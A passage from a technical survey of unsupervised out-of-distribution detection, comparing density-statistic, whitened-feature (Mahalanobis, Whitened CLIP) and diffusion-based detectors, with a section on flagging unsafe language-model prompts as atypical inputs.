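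Huang and colleagues also prove that if ID and OOD images are far enough apart, and the encoder and decoder are regular enough, then an OOD image either has a latent code far from the ID codes or is badly reconstructed. They acknowledge that the constants measuring this regularity are hard to determine for a real network. LPath also compares only the lengths of codes, not the distances between them that the theorem uses, so like the length test on flows, it misses a code that differs from the ID codes only in direction.

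### Complexity as a separate coordinate

Ahmadian and Lindsten (2021), in *Likelihood-free Out-of-Distribution Detection with Invertible Generative Models*, use a one-class SVM instead of the likelihood. Its inputs are a few features taken from the flow's latent vector and the complexity of the image. Without the likelihood, there is no need to compute the volume term, which saves a lot of time in residual flows because they can only approximate that term iteratively.

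Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, offer an explanation of why such a combination works. They made CIFAR-10 photographs simpler by averaging neighbouring pixels, or more complex by adding noise, and passed them through flows trained on the originals. Simpler images had shorter latent vectors in all five architectures they tried, and a higher volume term in the three where that term can vary. So simplifying an image tends to raise both parts of the likelihood, whereas in the CelebA example one part offset the other.

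Osada and colleagues suggest that a flow would place house numbers too far from the origin, but that their simplicity brings them closer. The two effects balance at a distance of about 55.4, which is typical for photographs but unusual for images as simple as the house numbers. A test of distance alone had an AUROC of 0.479 on this pair.

Their detector therefore fits a mixture of normal distributions to two numbers, the compressed size under JPEG2000 and the latent term. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the detector reached 0.915 on SVHN and 0.832 on CelebA using Glow, and 0.935 and 0.999 using a residual flow. Using i-ResNet, another invertible residual network, it reached only 0.623 on CelebA. The input complexity score, which adds the two kinds of information in fixed proportion, reached 0.941 on SVHN in their tests but 0.528 on CelebA.

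Their PixelCNN++ results need more caution. They report that adding complexity raised the AUROC for SVHN against CIFAR-10 from 0.019 to 0.915, but the baseline score seems to have the wrong sign. It detects single-colour images perfectly, although such models usually give these images the highest likelihood, and it also looks reversed when compared with Serrà and colleagues' PixelCNN++ results. Reversing the sign gives a baseline AUROC of 0.981, so adding complexity would have made detection worse on this pair.

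On the most common pairs, the combined detectors compare as follows. The figures for combined tests are those that Huang and colleagues quote.

| Method | Second stage | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | FashionMNIST / MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoSE | KDE | 0.973 (Glow) | 0.569 (Glow) | 0.998 (VAE) |
| Combined tests | Fisher's method | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| LPath, one VAE | COPOD | 0.99 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
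| Complexity and latent term | Normal mixture | 0.915 (Glow) | not tested | not tested |

LPath has the best results despite using a small VAE whose likelihood bound scores only 0.08 on SVHN. Huang and colleagues credit their choice of statistics, but LPath also differs from DoSE in its model and second stage, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible. No method does well on CIFAR-100. If OOD photographs have nearly the same statistics as ID ones, a better boundary around those statistics can't separate them.

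### Choosing statistics and settings without OOD data

These researchers all knew beforehand that SVHN images are simple and that their likelihoods are too high, so measuring complexity was an obvious choice. Osada and colleagues also justify their choice of architectures partly with plots in which SVHN and CelebA separate well from CIFAR-10. Someone using a detector on a scanner or a factory line has no such plot for the next fault, which may not change the complexity of the images.

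Morningstar and colleagues looked for a way to choose statistics from ID data alone. They derive a bound on how often ID inputs fall outside the typical region of a density $q$ fitted to the statistics. For single inputs and a tolerance $\epsilon$,

$$P(\text{outside}) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_p[\log q(x)]}{\epsilon^2}.$$

In practice, several statistics gave indistinguishable values, so DoSE uses them all. The bound could not have shown which statistic to use anyway, because it limits only false alarms, and a statistic that behaves perfectly on ID data can take the same values on OOD data.

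Including every available statistic is less safe than an experiment in "Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection" suggests. The experiment added useless statistics, random numbers with the same distribution for both datasets, to DoSE on FashionMNIST against MNIST. Adding 10,000 of them lowered the AUROC by only about 1%, and the paper concludes that there may be little need to choose statistics carefully. But these two datasets are easy to tell apart. The log-densities of 10,000 such numbers add noise with a standard deviation of about 100 nats to the difference between two images' scores. For the AUROC to stay so high, the digits must have scored some 200 nats worse than the clothing before the noise was added. If the gap were a single nat, as it might be for near-OOD photographs, the same noise would lower the AUROC to 0.504. Misleading statistics, on which OOD inputs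 look perfectly typical, did harm in much smaller numbers. About 20 were enough for the SVM and 100 for the KDE.

The second stage has its own settings, such as the kernel width, the number of mixture components, or $\nu$. Suppose a statistic is always near −3 or 3 on ID images, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around each value, and an OOD image has a value of 0. A KDE with a bandwidth of 0.5 gives 0 a density thousands of times lower than at the clusters. With a bandwidth of 5, the two clusters merge into one peak and 0 gets the highest density. The designer can set a threshold with 5% false alarms in either case, so the mistake doesn't show up in the false alarm rate. Held-out likelihood would favour the narrower bandwidth here, but a one-class SVM has no likelihood to compare. Morningstar and colleagues used the default settings of standard software libraries, which at least keeps the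 test data from influencing them.

A detector can also score well for unintended reasons. With CelebA as ID data, DoSE detected horizontally mirrored faces with an AUROC of 0.945 for the KDE and 0.985 for the SVM, while the AUROC for mirrored CIFAR-10 photographs was about 0.5. A mirrored face is still an ordinary face, so the detector may have picked up some asymmetry in how CelebA's images were cropped or compressed. It would then be correctly detecting a difference that few users care about.

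A more avoidable problem comes from fitting the second stage to the generative model's own training images, which the model fits better than new ones. Morningstar and colleagues found that this mismatch had a strong effect until they penalised large weights in Glow and changed the training schedule of the VAEs. Fitting the second stage to images held out from the generative model's training removes the mismatch directly. This leaves less data for training the generative model, but DoSE doesn't need many images to fit its few statistics.

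## Does scoring pretrained features work better, and what does whitening them measure?

Scoring a pretrained network's features usually works much better than scoring pixels. It even does well on near-OOD photographs, where pixel-based detectors barely beat chance. A common score is the length of the whitened feature vector. It measures how far an input departs from the training data, mostly in directions where that data hardly varies. It ranks inputs well, but treating it as an exact log-likelihood gives badly wrong thresholds.

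A feature vector, or embedding, is the list of numbers that a network, called the encoder, computes from an input, usually just before its final output. Image classifiers learn features that help tell objects apart, so these features should carry less of the fine texture that dominates a pixel likelihood.

### Flows on features

Kirichenko and colleagues passed images through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and trained a Real NVP on the resulting vectors of 1,792 values. The AUROCs, next to those of their Real NVPs trained on pixels, were:

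| Training data | OOD data | Pixels | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.9999 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 0.9999 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.9999 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 0.9998 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.990 | 1.000 |

The feature vectors have more than half as many values as the original images, which have 3,072, so lower dimension alone can't explain the improvement. The inversion is gone, but on CIFAR-10 against SVHN the flow still ranks about a quarter of pairs wrongly.

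In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) reached 0.961 on that pair. They trained a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, froze it, and fitted a Glow to its features. They attribute much of their success to rescaling every feature vector to unit length and training the flow for only one epoch.

The reason for rescaling comes from the classifier's last layer. Ignoring a constant, it computes the class scores from the feature vector $z$ as

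$$W^\top z = \|z\|\,(W^\top \hat z),$$

where $\hat z$ is $z$ divided by its length. The direction determines which class scores highest, and the length determines by how much. An exceptionally clear photograph of a cat may have an unusually long feature vector, and a flow fitted to the raw vectors would flag it. Rescaling raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.856 to 0.965 and on CIFAR-100 from 0.577 to 0.859. (The figure for SVHN differs slightly between their experiments.)

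Longer training made detection worse, with AUROC on SVHN falling from 0.961 after the first epoch to 0.844 after a thousand. The likelihood of the SVHN images rose during training, along with that of the photographs. Rescaling the vectors to unit length may contribute, because it puts them on the surface of a sphere, which has no volume. A flow can raise its density there without limit, and OOD vectors lie on the same surface. Kirichenko and colleagues trained their feature flows for 120 epochs, which may be one reason for their weaker result on SVHN.

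A designer can't find the best stopping point from ID data, because it comes long before the held-out likelihood stops improving. The best stopping point also varies with the OOD dataset. Cook and colleagues trained for one epoch throughout, but they used the AUROC on OOD data to learn that stopping early helps.

Their most prominent result is an AUROC of 0.982 for distinguishing ImageNet from Textures, a set of close-up photographs of surfaces. They compared the flow with scores computed from the outputs of the same ResNet-50 classifier. The strongest of these, ReAct, clips the largest feature values before computing the score.

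| OOD data | Highest class probability | ReAct | Flow on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 0.805 | 0.904 | 0.982 |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.884 | 0.964 | 0.818 |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.816 | 0.944 | 0.786 |
| Places (scenes) | 0.805 | 0.919 | 0.725 |

On the last three datasets, the flow did worse than every classifier-based score tested, including the simplest. But with another classifier, Swin-T, it had the highest AUROC on every dataset except Places. The flow's performance therefore depends heavily on the choice of encoder.

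The choice of flow matters less. Real NVP, Glow and a residual flow reached 0.863, 0.859 and 0.803 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Cook and colleagues also fitted flows to the features of 80 ImageNet classifiers, and the AUROC on Textures correlated at 0.72 with how tightly the features of each class clustered.

### Whitening and the Mahalanobis distance

If the encoder does most of the work, a much simpler density model may be enough. The simplest is a single normal distribution with the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the training features. The covariance matrix can be written as

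$$\Sigma = Q\Lambda Q^\top.$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions along which the features are uncorrelated, and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the variance along each. Whitening turns a feature vector $x$ into

$$w = \Lambda^{-1/2}Q^\top(x-\mu).$$

This subtracts the mean, rotates the vector to the new directions, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Over the training data, the results have zero mean, unit variance and no correlation. The squared length of $w$ is

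$$\|w\|^2 = (x-\mu)^\top Q\Lambda^{-1}Q^\top(x-\mu) = (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

which is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean. Gula and Bertoldo (2023), in *Gaussian Image Anomaly Detection with Greedy Eigencomponent Selection*, derive the same identity. (They multiply the whitening matrix by itself where they should use its transpose, but the result is correct.) There are other whitening matrices, as Ben Hayun, Betser and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods*, point out, because rotating $w$ leaves it white. The rotation doesn't change its length, so all of them give the same detection score.

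If the $d$ features follow a normal distribution, the log-likelihood is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac12\left(d\ln 2\pi + \ln\det\Sigma + \|w\|^2\right).$$

Only the last term depends on the input, so the length of the whitened vector determines the log-likelihood. Whitening is a linear normalizing flow, so its volume term is the same for every input.

Take two uncorrelated features with variances 4 and 0.01:

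| Offset from mean | Ordinary distance | Whitened vector | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0, 5) | 25 |

The second input is four times closer to the mean, but it lies five standard deviations away in a direction where the data hardly varies. Its log-density is 12 nats lower. On real features, the choice of distance can make a large difference. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones and got an AUROC of 0.733 with the ordinary distance from the mean and 0.944 with the Mahalanobis distance.

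The score is sensitive to errors in the small variances because it divides by them. Detectors therefore often add a constant $\lambda$ to every variance before inverting the matrix. In the example, $\lambda = 1$ changes the scores to $4/5 = 0.80$ and $0.25/1.01 = 0.25$, which reverses the ranking.

The same calculation on pixels gives the usual inversion, as Wang and colleagues found with their linear model, so any success on features must come from the encoder.

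### Detection without labels on frozen encoders

Earlier detectors usually used class labels to calculate Mahalanobis distances. They estimated a mean for each class and a shared covariance, then scored each input by its distance to the nearest class mean. Using labels helps when the features form separate clusters. Suppose one feature is near −3 for cats and near 3 for trucks, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. The overall mean is 0, so a detector without labels gives an input at 0 a squared distance of 0, the most normal score possible. With class means, the squared distance is $3^2/0.5^2 = 36$.

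Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested how much labels matter with modern encoders. They used DINOv3, an image encoder that learns without labels, in three sizes and without further training. One detector was the Mahalanobis distance from a single overall mean. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features and compares the slope and curvature of the log-density at each input. To prevent differences in resolution from giving away the answer, they shrank the images from the small datasets to 32 by 32 pixels before enlarging them for the encoder. The AUROCs were:

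| Detector | DINOv3 size | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 / SSB-hard | ImageNet-200 / NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Small | 0.997 | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| Mahalanobis | Base | 0.990 | 0.923 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| Mahalanobis | Large | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.865 | 0.908 |
| ReSCOPED | Small | 0.994 | 0.864 | 0.617 | 0.612 |
| ReSCOPED | Base | 0.968 | 0.919 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
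| ReSCOPED | Large | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.855 | 0.910 |

ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and SSB-hard and NINCO are near-OOD test sets for it. The result on CIFAR-100 is much better than the roughly 0.57 to 0.62 that detectors built on flow and VAE statistics reached on that pair.

Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as encoders improve. On the two ImageNet-200 tests, the average gap between the detectors shrank from 0.093 with the small encoder to 0.005 with the large one. This is more convincing than the convergence on the small datasets, where both detectors already score close to 1. But results from only two detectors are limited evidence about detectors in general.

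They also tested language models, using the average of a model's internal vectors over a text. In CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant, the OOD inputs are requests of a kind missing from the training data. The Mahalanobis AUROC there rose from 0.856 with the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to 0.903 with a larger one (4 billion). On SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, the larger model reached 0.951, but the much older and smaller BERT reached 0.965, so larger or newer encoders are not always better for OOD detection.

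A language model computes these vectors while processing a prompt, so a detector can check the prompt before the model starts its answer. ReSCOPED added about 5.4 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, and the Mahalanobis distance needs only a matrix multiplication.

### Industrial inspection

Factory inspection is a natural use for these detectors because factories have many images of good products and few of defects. The MVTec-AD dataset covers 15 kinds of objects and surfaces, with 3,629 defect-free training images and 73 types of defect in its test sets, such as scratches, dents and missing parts. Gula and Bertoldo took features of these images from nine layers of an EfficientNet trained on ImageNet, averaged each feature over the image, and computed Mahalanobis distances separately for each kind of product.

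Each product has only about 240 training images, but the last layer has roughly 1,000 features. The training images therefore don't vary in about 760 directions, and the usual covariance matrix has no inverse. Gula and Bertoldo use the Ledoit–Wolf estimator, which sets the amount of regularization from the data. In those 760 directions, the estimated variance comes entirely from the regularization.

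Gula and Bertoldo asked which whitened coordinates to keep. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions with the most variance. Negated PCA keeps those with the least, which makes sense if good products vary in position or lighting but a scratch changes something that is the same in all good products. Gula and Bertoldo instead started with no coordinates and repeatedly added the one that raised the AUROC most.

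When they chose the coordinates using the test set, 30 to 40 were enough for high AUROCs, and fewer than ten gave nearly perfect results for products such as bottles and hazelnuts. Both variance-based rules did clearly worse. But the advantage didn't carry over reliably when they chose coordinates using some defects and tested on others, so a small set that detects known defects almost perfectly may miss new ones.

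### Whitened CLIP

CLIP is an encoder trained on pairs of images and captions. In 2025, Roy Betser, Meir Yossef Levi and Guy Gilboa proposed Whitened CLIP, which whitens CLIP's embeddings and uses the squared length of the result as a substitute for the log-likelihood of an image or caption. It requires no training beyond estimating a mean and covariance. Others have since applied the idea to OOD detection and to generated images and video.

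Converting a whitened vector's length into a log-likelihood requires the whitened vectors to follow a standard normal distribution. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) reports that Betser and colleagues supported this with tests on 5,000 images and their captions. They split the data into 20 groups of 250 and tested each of the 768 coordinates in each group for normality. About 98% of the image tests and 90% of the caption tests passed.

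Ahnouch and Elaachak reproduced most of these figures but dispute the conclusion. In high dimensions, nearly any single projection of the data looks roughly normal, even when the full distribution is not. The groups were also too small to reveal moderate departures from normality. When they tested all 5,000 inputs as one group, only 26.4% of the image coordinates and 2.6% of the caption coordinates passed, compared with 96.4% for Gaussian data.

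The vectors' lengths give a more direct test of normality. A standard normal vector in 768 dimensions has an average length of about 27.7, with a standard deviation of 0.707. Betser and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 3.94 for images and listed a theoretical value of 3.96. Ahnouch and Elaachak trace the 3.96 to the formula $\sqrt{768-m^2}$, with the measured average length $m = 27.43$ in place of the theoretical average. Whitening makes the average squared length of the data used to fit it equal to 768, so the formula returns the standard deviation of the sample's lengths whatever their distribution. The agreement between 3.94 and 3.96 is therefore not evidence that the data is normal.

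For a fairer comparison, Ahnouch and Elaachak generated Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the real embeddings and processed both identically. They tested six encoders: four versions of CLIP, the similar SigLIP, and DINOv2, which preceded DINOv3 and learns from images alone. The spread of the whitened lengths was 5.90 to 7.55 times as large for the real embeddings as for the Gaussian data.

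CLIP's training gives no reason to expect Gaussian lengths, because its loss depends on the angles between embeddings and not on their lengths. When Ahnouch and Elaachak multiplied every embedding in a batch by its own random factor, the loss stayed the same to all six printed decimals.

### How near-normal coordinates give abnormal lengths

Suppose each input multiplies the variance of all its whitened coordinates by its own factor $s$, which averages 1 and has variance $V$. Given $s$, the squared length of $m$ such coordinates averages $ms$, with variance $2ms^2$. Averaging over inputs, the total variance is $m^2V + 2m(1+V)$, compared with $2m$ for Gaussian data. The ratio is

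$$1 + V\left(1+\frac m2\right).$$

With $m=673$ and $V=0.123$, the variance of the squared length is 42.5 times the Gaussian value, and its standard deviation is 6.5 times as large. The excess kurtosis of a single coordinate, a measure of how heavy its tails are, is only $3V = 0.37$, compared with 0 for a normal distribution. The common factor barely changes any one coordinate, but its effects add up in the squared length, which sums over hundreds of coordinates.

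Real embeddings behave much like this. Ahnouch and Elaachak split the 673 low-variance directions of a CLIP model into two halves and measured each embedding's squared length in both halves. The two squared lengths had a correlation of 0.76, compared with −0.08 for the Gaussian copy. So an image that is unusual in one set of directions tends to be unusual in the other.

Whitening gives the low-variance directions most of their influence. In the same model, the 95 directions of highest variance account for 66% of the total variance before whitening. Whitening sets the variance of every direction to 1, so those 95 then contribute only $95/768$, or 12%, of the average squared length. The other 88% comes from directions in which the original features hardly varied.

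Ahnouch and Elaachak then tested which part detects OOD images. They fitted the whitening to 2,500 images from one dataset and averaged the AUROC over five OOD datasets:

| Encoder | ID data | All directions | Low-variance only | High-variance only | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | COCO | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.414 | 0.688 |
| CLIP | CIFAR-100 | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.801 | 0.895 |
| DINOv2 | COCO | 0.974 | 0.973 | 0.167 | 0.957 |
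| DINOv2 | CIFAR-100 | 0.907 | 0.916 | 0.212 | 0.939 |

COCO is a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The low-variance directions alone do as well as the full score, or slightly better. Ahnouch and Elaachak conclude that the high-variance directions carry no signal, but that conclusion is too strong, since those directions reached 0.801 in one case.

The AUROCs of 0.167 and 0.212 are a form of likelihood inversion. In DINOv2's leading directions, OOD images lie closer to the centre than ID images, just as SVHN lies inside CIFAR-10 in pixel space. As the example of cats and trucks shows, this can happen because directions that separate ID classes have high variance, and an unfamiliar image may fall between the classes. The full score still works because the low-variance directions outweigh the leading ones.

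The whitened length seems to measure how isolated an image is among the training images. Its correlation with the distance to an image's 20 nearest neighbours averaged 0.80 across encoders. Among COCO images, its correlation with compressed file size was close to zero (−0.09 to −0.04). Complexity therefore affects the whitened length far less than it affects a pixel likelihood, which Serrà and colleagues could largely predict from compressed size across datasets.

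### Wrong thresholds and how to recalibrate them

The excess spread hardly matters for AUROC, which depends only on ranking. It matters a great deal for someone who takes a threshold from the normal distribution. For CLIP's image embeddings, Ahnouch and Elaachak found these false alarm rates:

| Intended rate | Gaussian threshold | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.3% | 10.1% |
| 5% | 35.8% | 5.0% |
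| 1% | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 26.5% | 0.1% |

Far from the centre, at the length that 1% of images exceed, the Gaussian tail probability is wrong by a factor of $10^{31}$.

Their correction replaces the assumed distribution of lengths with a measured one. If all directions are equally likely, the probability of lengths near $r$ is spread over a sphere whose surface area grows as $r^{d-1}$. The negative log-density is therefore

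$$-\log f(w) = -\log p_R(r) + (d-1)\log r + \text{constant},$$

where $r = \|w\|$ and $p_R$ is the density of the lengths. The Gaussian formula corresponds to one particular choice of $p_R$. The recalibration instead estimates $p_R$ from data, for example with a kernel density estimate. This is much easier than estimating a density in 768 dimensions, because $r$ is a single number.

Unless $p_R$ rises extremely steeply, the corrected score still increases with length, so the ranking stays the same. Setting the threshold from the lengths of held-out ID images therefore gives the same decisions without the formula. The correction is more useful for comparing log-likelihoods across kinds of data. For one pair of image and caption scores, the difference was 98 nats under the Gaussian formula and 53 after the correction.

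Setting the threshold would require held-out data even if the features were Gaussian. Suppose we estimate the covariance of 768 Gaussian features from 2,500 inputs. The estimate fits those inputs too closely, so the average squared length of new ID inputs after whitening is about 1,110 instead of 768. The theoretical threshold for 1% false alarms is about 862, which would flag nearly all new ID inputs.

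Recalibration also leaves one error, because length and direction are not independent in real embeddings. A threshold meant to flag 1% of images flagged 3.65% of those whose embeddings pointed away from the direction of highest variance, and none of those aligned with it. When Ahnouch and Elaachak adjusted for that direction, only 60% of the most suspicious 1% of images stayed in that group. They consider rankings safe overall, but the change would matter to anyone investigating individual alarms.

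Ben Hayun and colleagues, including the three developers of Whitened CLIP, detect generated videos without Gaussian thresholds. Their detector whitens the DINOv3 embeddings of single frames and, separately, the normalized changes between frames. It converts the score from each to a percentile among real videos and averages the two percentiles. They chose percentiles because the two scores have different scales, but percentiles also remain valid when the lengths aren't Gaussian. The AUROC was 0.81 on videos from OpenAI's Sora and 0.78 on videos from Pika, another generator.

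### Treating unsafe prompts as out-of-distribution

Ganguly and colleagues apply the same general approach to language-model safety. They train their detector, T3, on about 40,000 instructions, all harmless, and it flags prompts that are unlike them.

T3 passes each prompt through three text encoders and computes four nearest-neighbour statistics from each embedding, rather than fitting a Gaussian to the embeddings. Two of the statistics describe whether, and how often, the prompt falls in the neighbourhoods of known safe prompts. The other two describe whether any safe prompts fall in the new prompt's neighbourhood, and how many. A mixture of normal distributions or a one-class SVM, fitted to safe prompts, turns the twelve numbers into a detection score.

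On six benchmarks of toxic and hateful text, the SVM version had AUROCs between 0.963 and 0.994. On OffensEval, one of the six, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe texts when set to catch 95% of toxic ones. Ganguly and colleagues compare this with 75.2% for DuoGuard, a specialised safety model that they call the best baseline, but in their results Perspective API, a commercial service, had a lower rate of 51.7%. Perspective API also did slightly better than T3 on another benchmark, Civil Comments.

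These tests may also be easier than they look. The safe texts are instructions written for chatbots, while most of the toxic ones come from social media and online comments. A detector could separate the two by style without recognising harm. T3 did much worse on several benchmarks where harmful requests look more like ordinary instructions:

| Benchmark | T3, mixture | T3, SVM | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
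| AdvBench | 0.968 | 0.958 | 0.867 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.759 | 0.862 | 0.790 |
| HarmBench | 0.758 | 0.810 | 0.860 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.828 | 0.759 | 0.850 |
| BeaverTails | 0.728 | 0.608 | 0.807 |
| XSTest | 0.679 | 0.580 | 0.801 |

PolyGuard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, had a higher AUROC than both versions of T3 on four of the six. A harmful request can be phrased in typical language, and T3 uses only atypical language as evidence of harm.

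T3's score also depends on what else is in the batch, because it measures the size of a new prompt's neighbourhood by its distance to other test prompts. For example, a hundred similar insults in one batch have small neighbourhoods that contain no safe prompts, while a single insult among varied prompts has a larger one. Results from batches may therefore not carry over to inputs that arrive one at a time, as with Song and colleagues' use of batch normalization.

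### In what sense are these detectors unsupervised?

All of these detectors can be fitted without class labels or OOD examples, but their encoders add information from pretraining. Cook and colleagues describe their method as fully unsupervised, yet their CIFAR-10 encoder was trained on the labels of all ten classes. Those labels probably helped detection, since the flows worked best on features that cluster by class. Someone with unlabelled images and no pretrained classifier couldn't use the method.

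DINOv3 is trained without labels on a very broad collection of images. That collection probably includes many objects like those in CIFAR-100, so they are unfamiliar only relative to the CIFAR-10 images used to fit the detector. This training doesn't teach the encoder to reject them, as negative training would. But unlike training a flow only on CIFAR-10, it gives the encoder a chance to learn features that distinguish them from the ID classes.

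The published results don't show how much each advantage contributes. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Cook and colleagues reached 0.859 with an encoder trained with labels and no outside images. Barkley and colleagues trained encoders on outside images without labels and reached between 0.864 and 0.970. The studies also used different detectors, and their encoders differed in size and architecture. A cleaner test would train the same encoder without labels on two image collections, one of which leaves out everything resembling the OOD data.

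Using features learned from other data is often acceptable in practice. The inspection experiments used an encoder trained on ordinary photographs, and its features still revealed many manufacturing defects. But the encoder limits what the detector can find. The features from Li and colleagues' classifier, for example, barely separated dogs from cats. If an encoder gives two inputs the same features, no flow or distance computed from those features can tell them apart.

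## How do detectors built on diffusion models work, and are they better?

A detector built on a diffusion model usually adds noise to an image and measures how a trained network responds as it removes the noise. The best of these detectors are much more reliable than the diffusion model's own likelihood, and two of them separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 far better than statistics from flows and VAEs do. It is less clear that they beat older detectors on the standard far-OOD pairs, because results for the same detector differ widely between papers.

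### Learning to remove noise

Training a diffusion model involves adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a training image $x$ to get $x_\sigma = x + \sigma\varepsilon$, then adjusting a network $D$, the denoiser, to minimise $\|D(x_\sigma) - x\|^2$. This is repeated at many noise levels, from barely visible noise to noise that almost completely hides the image. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps.

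Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. The squared error is smallest when the network returns their average, weighted by how probable each of them is. This average also reveals the gradient of the log-density. If $p_\sigma$ is the density of the noisy images, Tweedie's formula, which Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) derive in *DUO*, gives

$$D(x_\sigma) = x_\sigma + \sigma^2\,\nabla\log p_\sigma(x_\sigma).$$

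Subtracting the noisy image from the denoised one and dividing by $\sigma^2$ therefore gives the gradient, and no one has to compute the density itself. (Papers call this gradient the "score", which has nothing to do with a detection score.)

For example, let the data be a single standard normal variable and let $\sigma = 1$. The noisy values have variance 2, so the gradient is $-x_\sigma/2$ and the best denoiser returns $x_\sigma/2$. It turns a noisy value of 3 into 1.5, because half of the variance is noise.

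The derivative of the denoiser shows how uncertain the clean image remains once we have seen the noisy one:

$$\mathrm{Cov}[x \mid x_\sigma] = \sigma^2\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial x_\sigma} = \sigma^2\bigl(I + \sigma^2\,\nabla^2\log p_\sigma(x_\sigma)\bigr).$$

In the example this posterior variance is 0.5, for every noisy value.

### Reconstruction error

The most obvious detection score is the error that training minimises,

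$$s(x) = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\,\|D(x+\sigma\varepsilon) - x\|^2.$$

The network should restore familiar images better than unfamiliar ones. Graham and colleagues used this idea in *Denoising Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023). Their detector, DDPM-OOD, restores an image from several noise levels, which takes 350 network evaluations. Liu and colleagues proposed LMD the same year. It hides parts of the image, has the diffusion model fill them in, and uses the distance $d(x,\hat x)$ between the original and the result. This takes 10,000 evaluations.

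The simple denoising error has the same weakness as the likelihood. When Javid and colleagues used it alone to detect SVHN images as OOD, the AUROC was 0.148 with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and 0.122 with CIFAR-100. With SVHN as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, it was 0.993.

They explain this by splitting the difference in average error into two parts. Let $D_P$ and $D_Q$ be perfect denoisers for the ID distribution $P$ and the OOD distribution $Q$, and let $U_P$ and $U_Q$ be the average error each makes on its own data. Then

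$$\mathbb{E}_Q[s] - \mathbb{E}_P[s] = (U_Q - U_P) + \mathbb{E}_Q\|D_Q - D_P\|^2.$$

The first term is the difference in how hard the two kinds of data are to denoise, even with the right denoiser for each. The second term is the extra error from using the wrong denoiser, and it is never negative. If OOD images are much easier to denoise, the first term is negative and can outweigh the second.

The two bell curves from the entropy argument, with variance 1 for $P$ and 0.25 for $Q$, are an example. With $\sigma=1$, the errors per dimension are $U_P = 0.5$ and $U_Q = 0.2$ when each distribution has its own ideal denoiser. Using the denoiser for $P$ on data from $Q$ adds 0.1125 to the error. The OOD error minus the ID error is then $-0.3 + 0.1125 = -0.1875$, so a perfect ID denoiser restores the OOD data better than the ID data.

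The identity for the likelihood has the same form, with a divergence measuring the extra loss from using the wrong model and an entropy difference in place of $U_Q - U_P$. Replacing the likelihood with reconstruction error doesn't avoid the problem, because smooth images are easy both to predict and to denoise.

To check the explanation on real images, Javid and colleagues also used a denoiser trained on the house numbers in SVHN. House numbers were indeed easier to denoise than photographs, and the extra error from using a denoiser not trained on them offset only 18 to 51% of that advantage.

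In *EigenScore*, Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025) had argued that the error must be larger on OOD data on average. Their inequality shows that the ID denoiser does worse on OOD images than a denoiser trained on those images would. But a detector compares the ID denoiser's errors on OOD and ID images, which the inequality doesn't cover. The later paper, which Shirin Shoushtari also co-wrote, adds the missing term.

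### The path from image to noise

A diffusion model can also be run deterministically from an image to noise, much like a continuous flow. *The Signal in the Noise* tests the noise vector at the end of such a path. DiffPath, which Heng and colleagues introduced in 2024 in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, measures the path itself. Shoushtari and colleagues give two of its statistics as

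$$\sqrt{\sum_t\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\sum_t\|\partial_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ is the network's estimate of the noise in the image at step $t$, and this estimate is proportional to the gradient of the log-density. The first statistic measures how large the estimates are along the path, and the second measures how quickly they change. A ten-step path takes ten network evaluations.

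For both statistics, neither a high value nor a low one always indicates an OOD input. Shoushtari and colleagues found that both were lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, while for CIFAR-100 they overlapped heavily with the ID values. A detector therefore has to learn from ID images which values are normal.

Heng and colleagues use one diffusion model, trained on CelebA, for every ID dataset, so a new ID dataset requires only new reference values. But when CelebA is the OOD dataset, the model has already trained on faces from that distribution, so the detector isn't unsupervised in the strict sense of never using OOD data.

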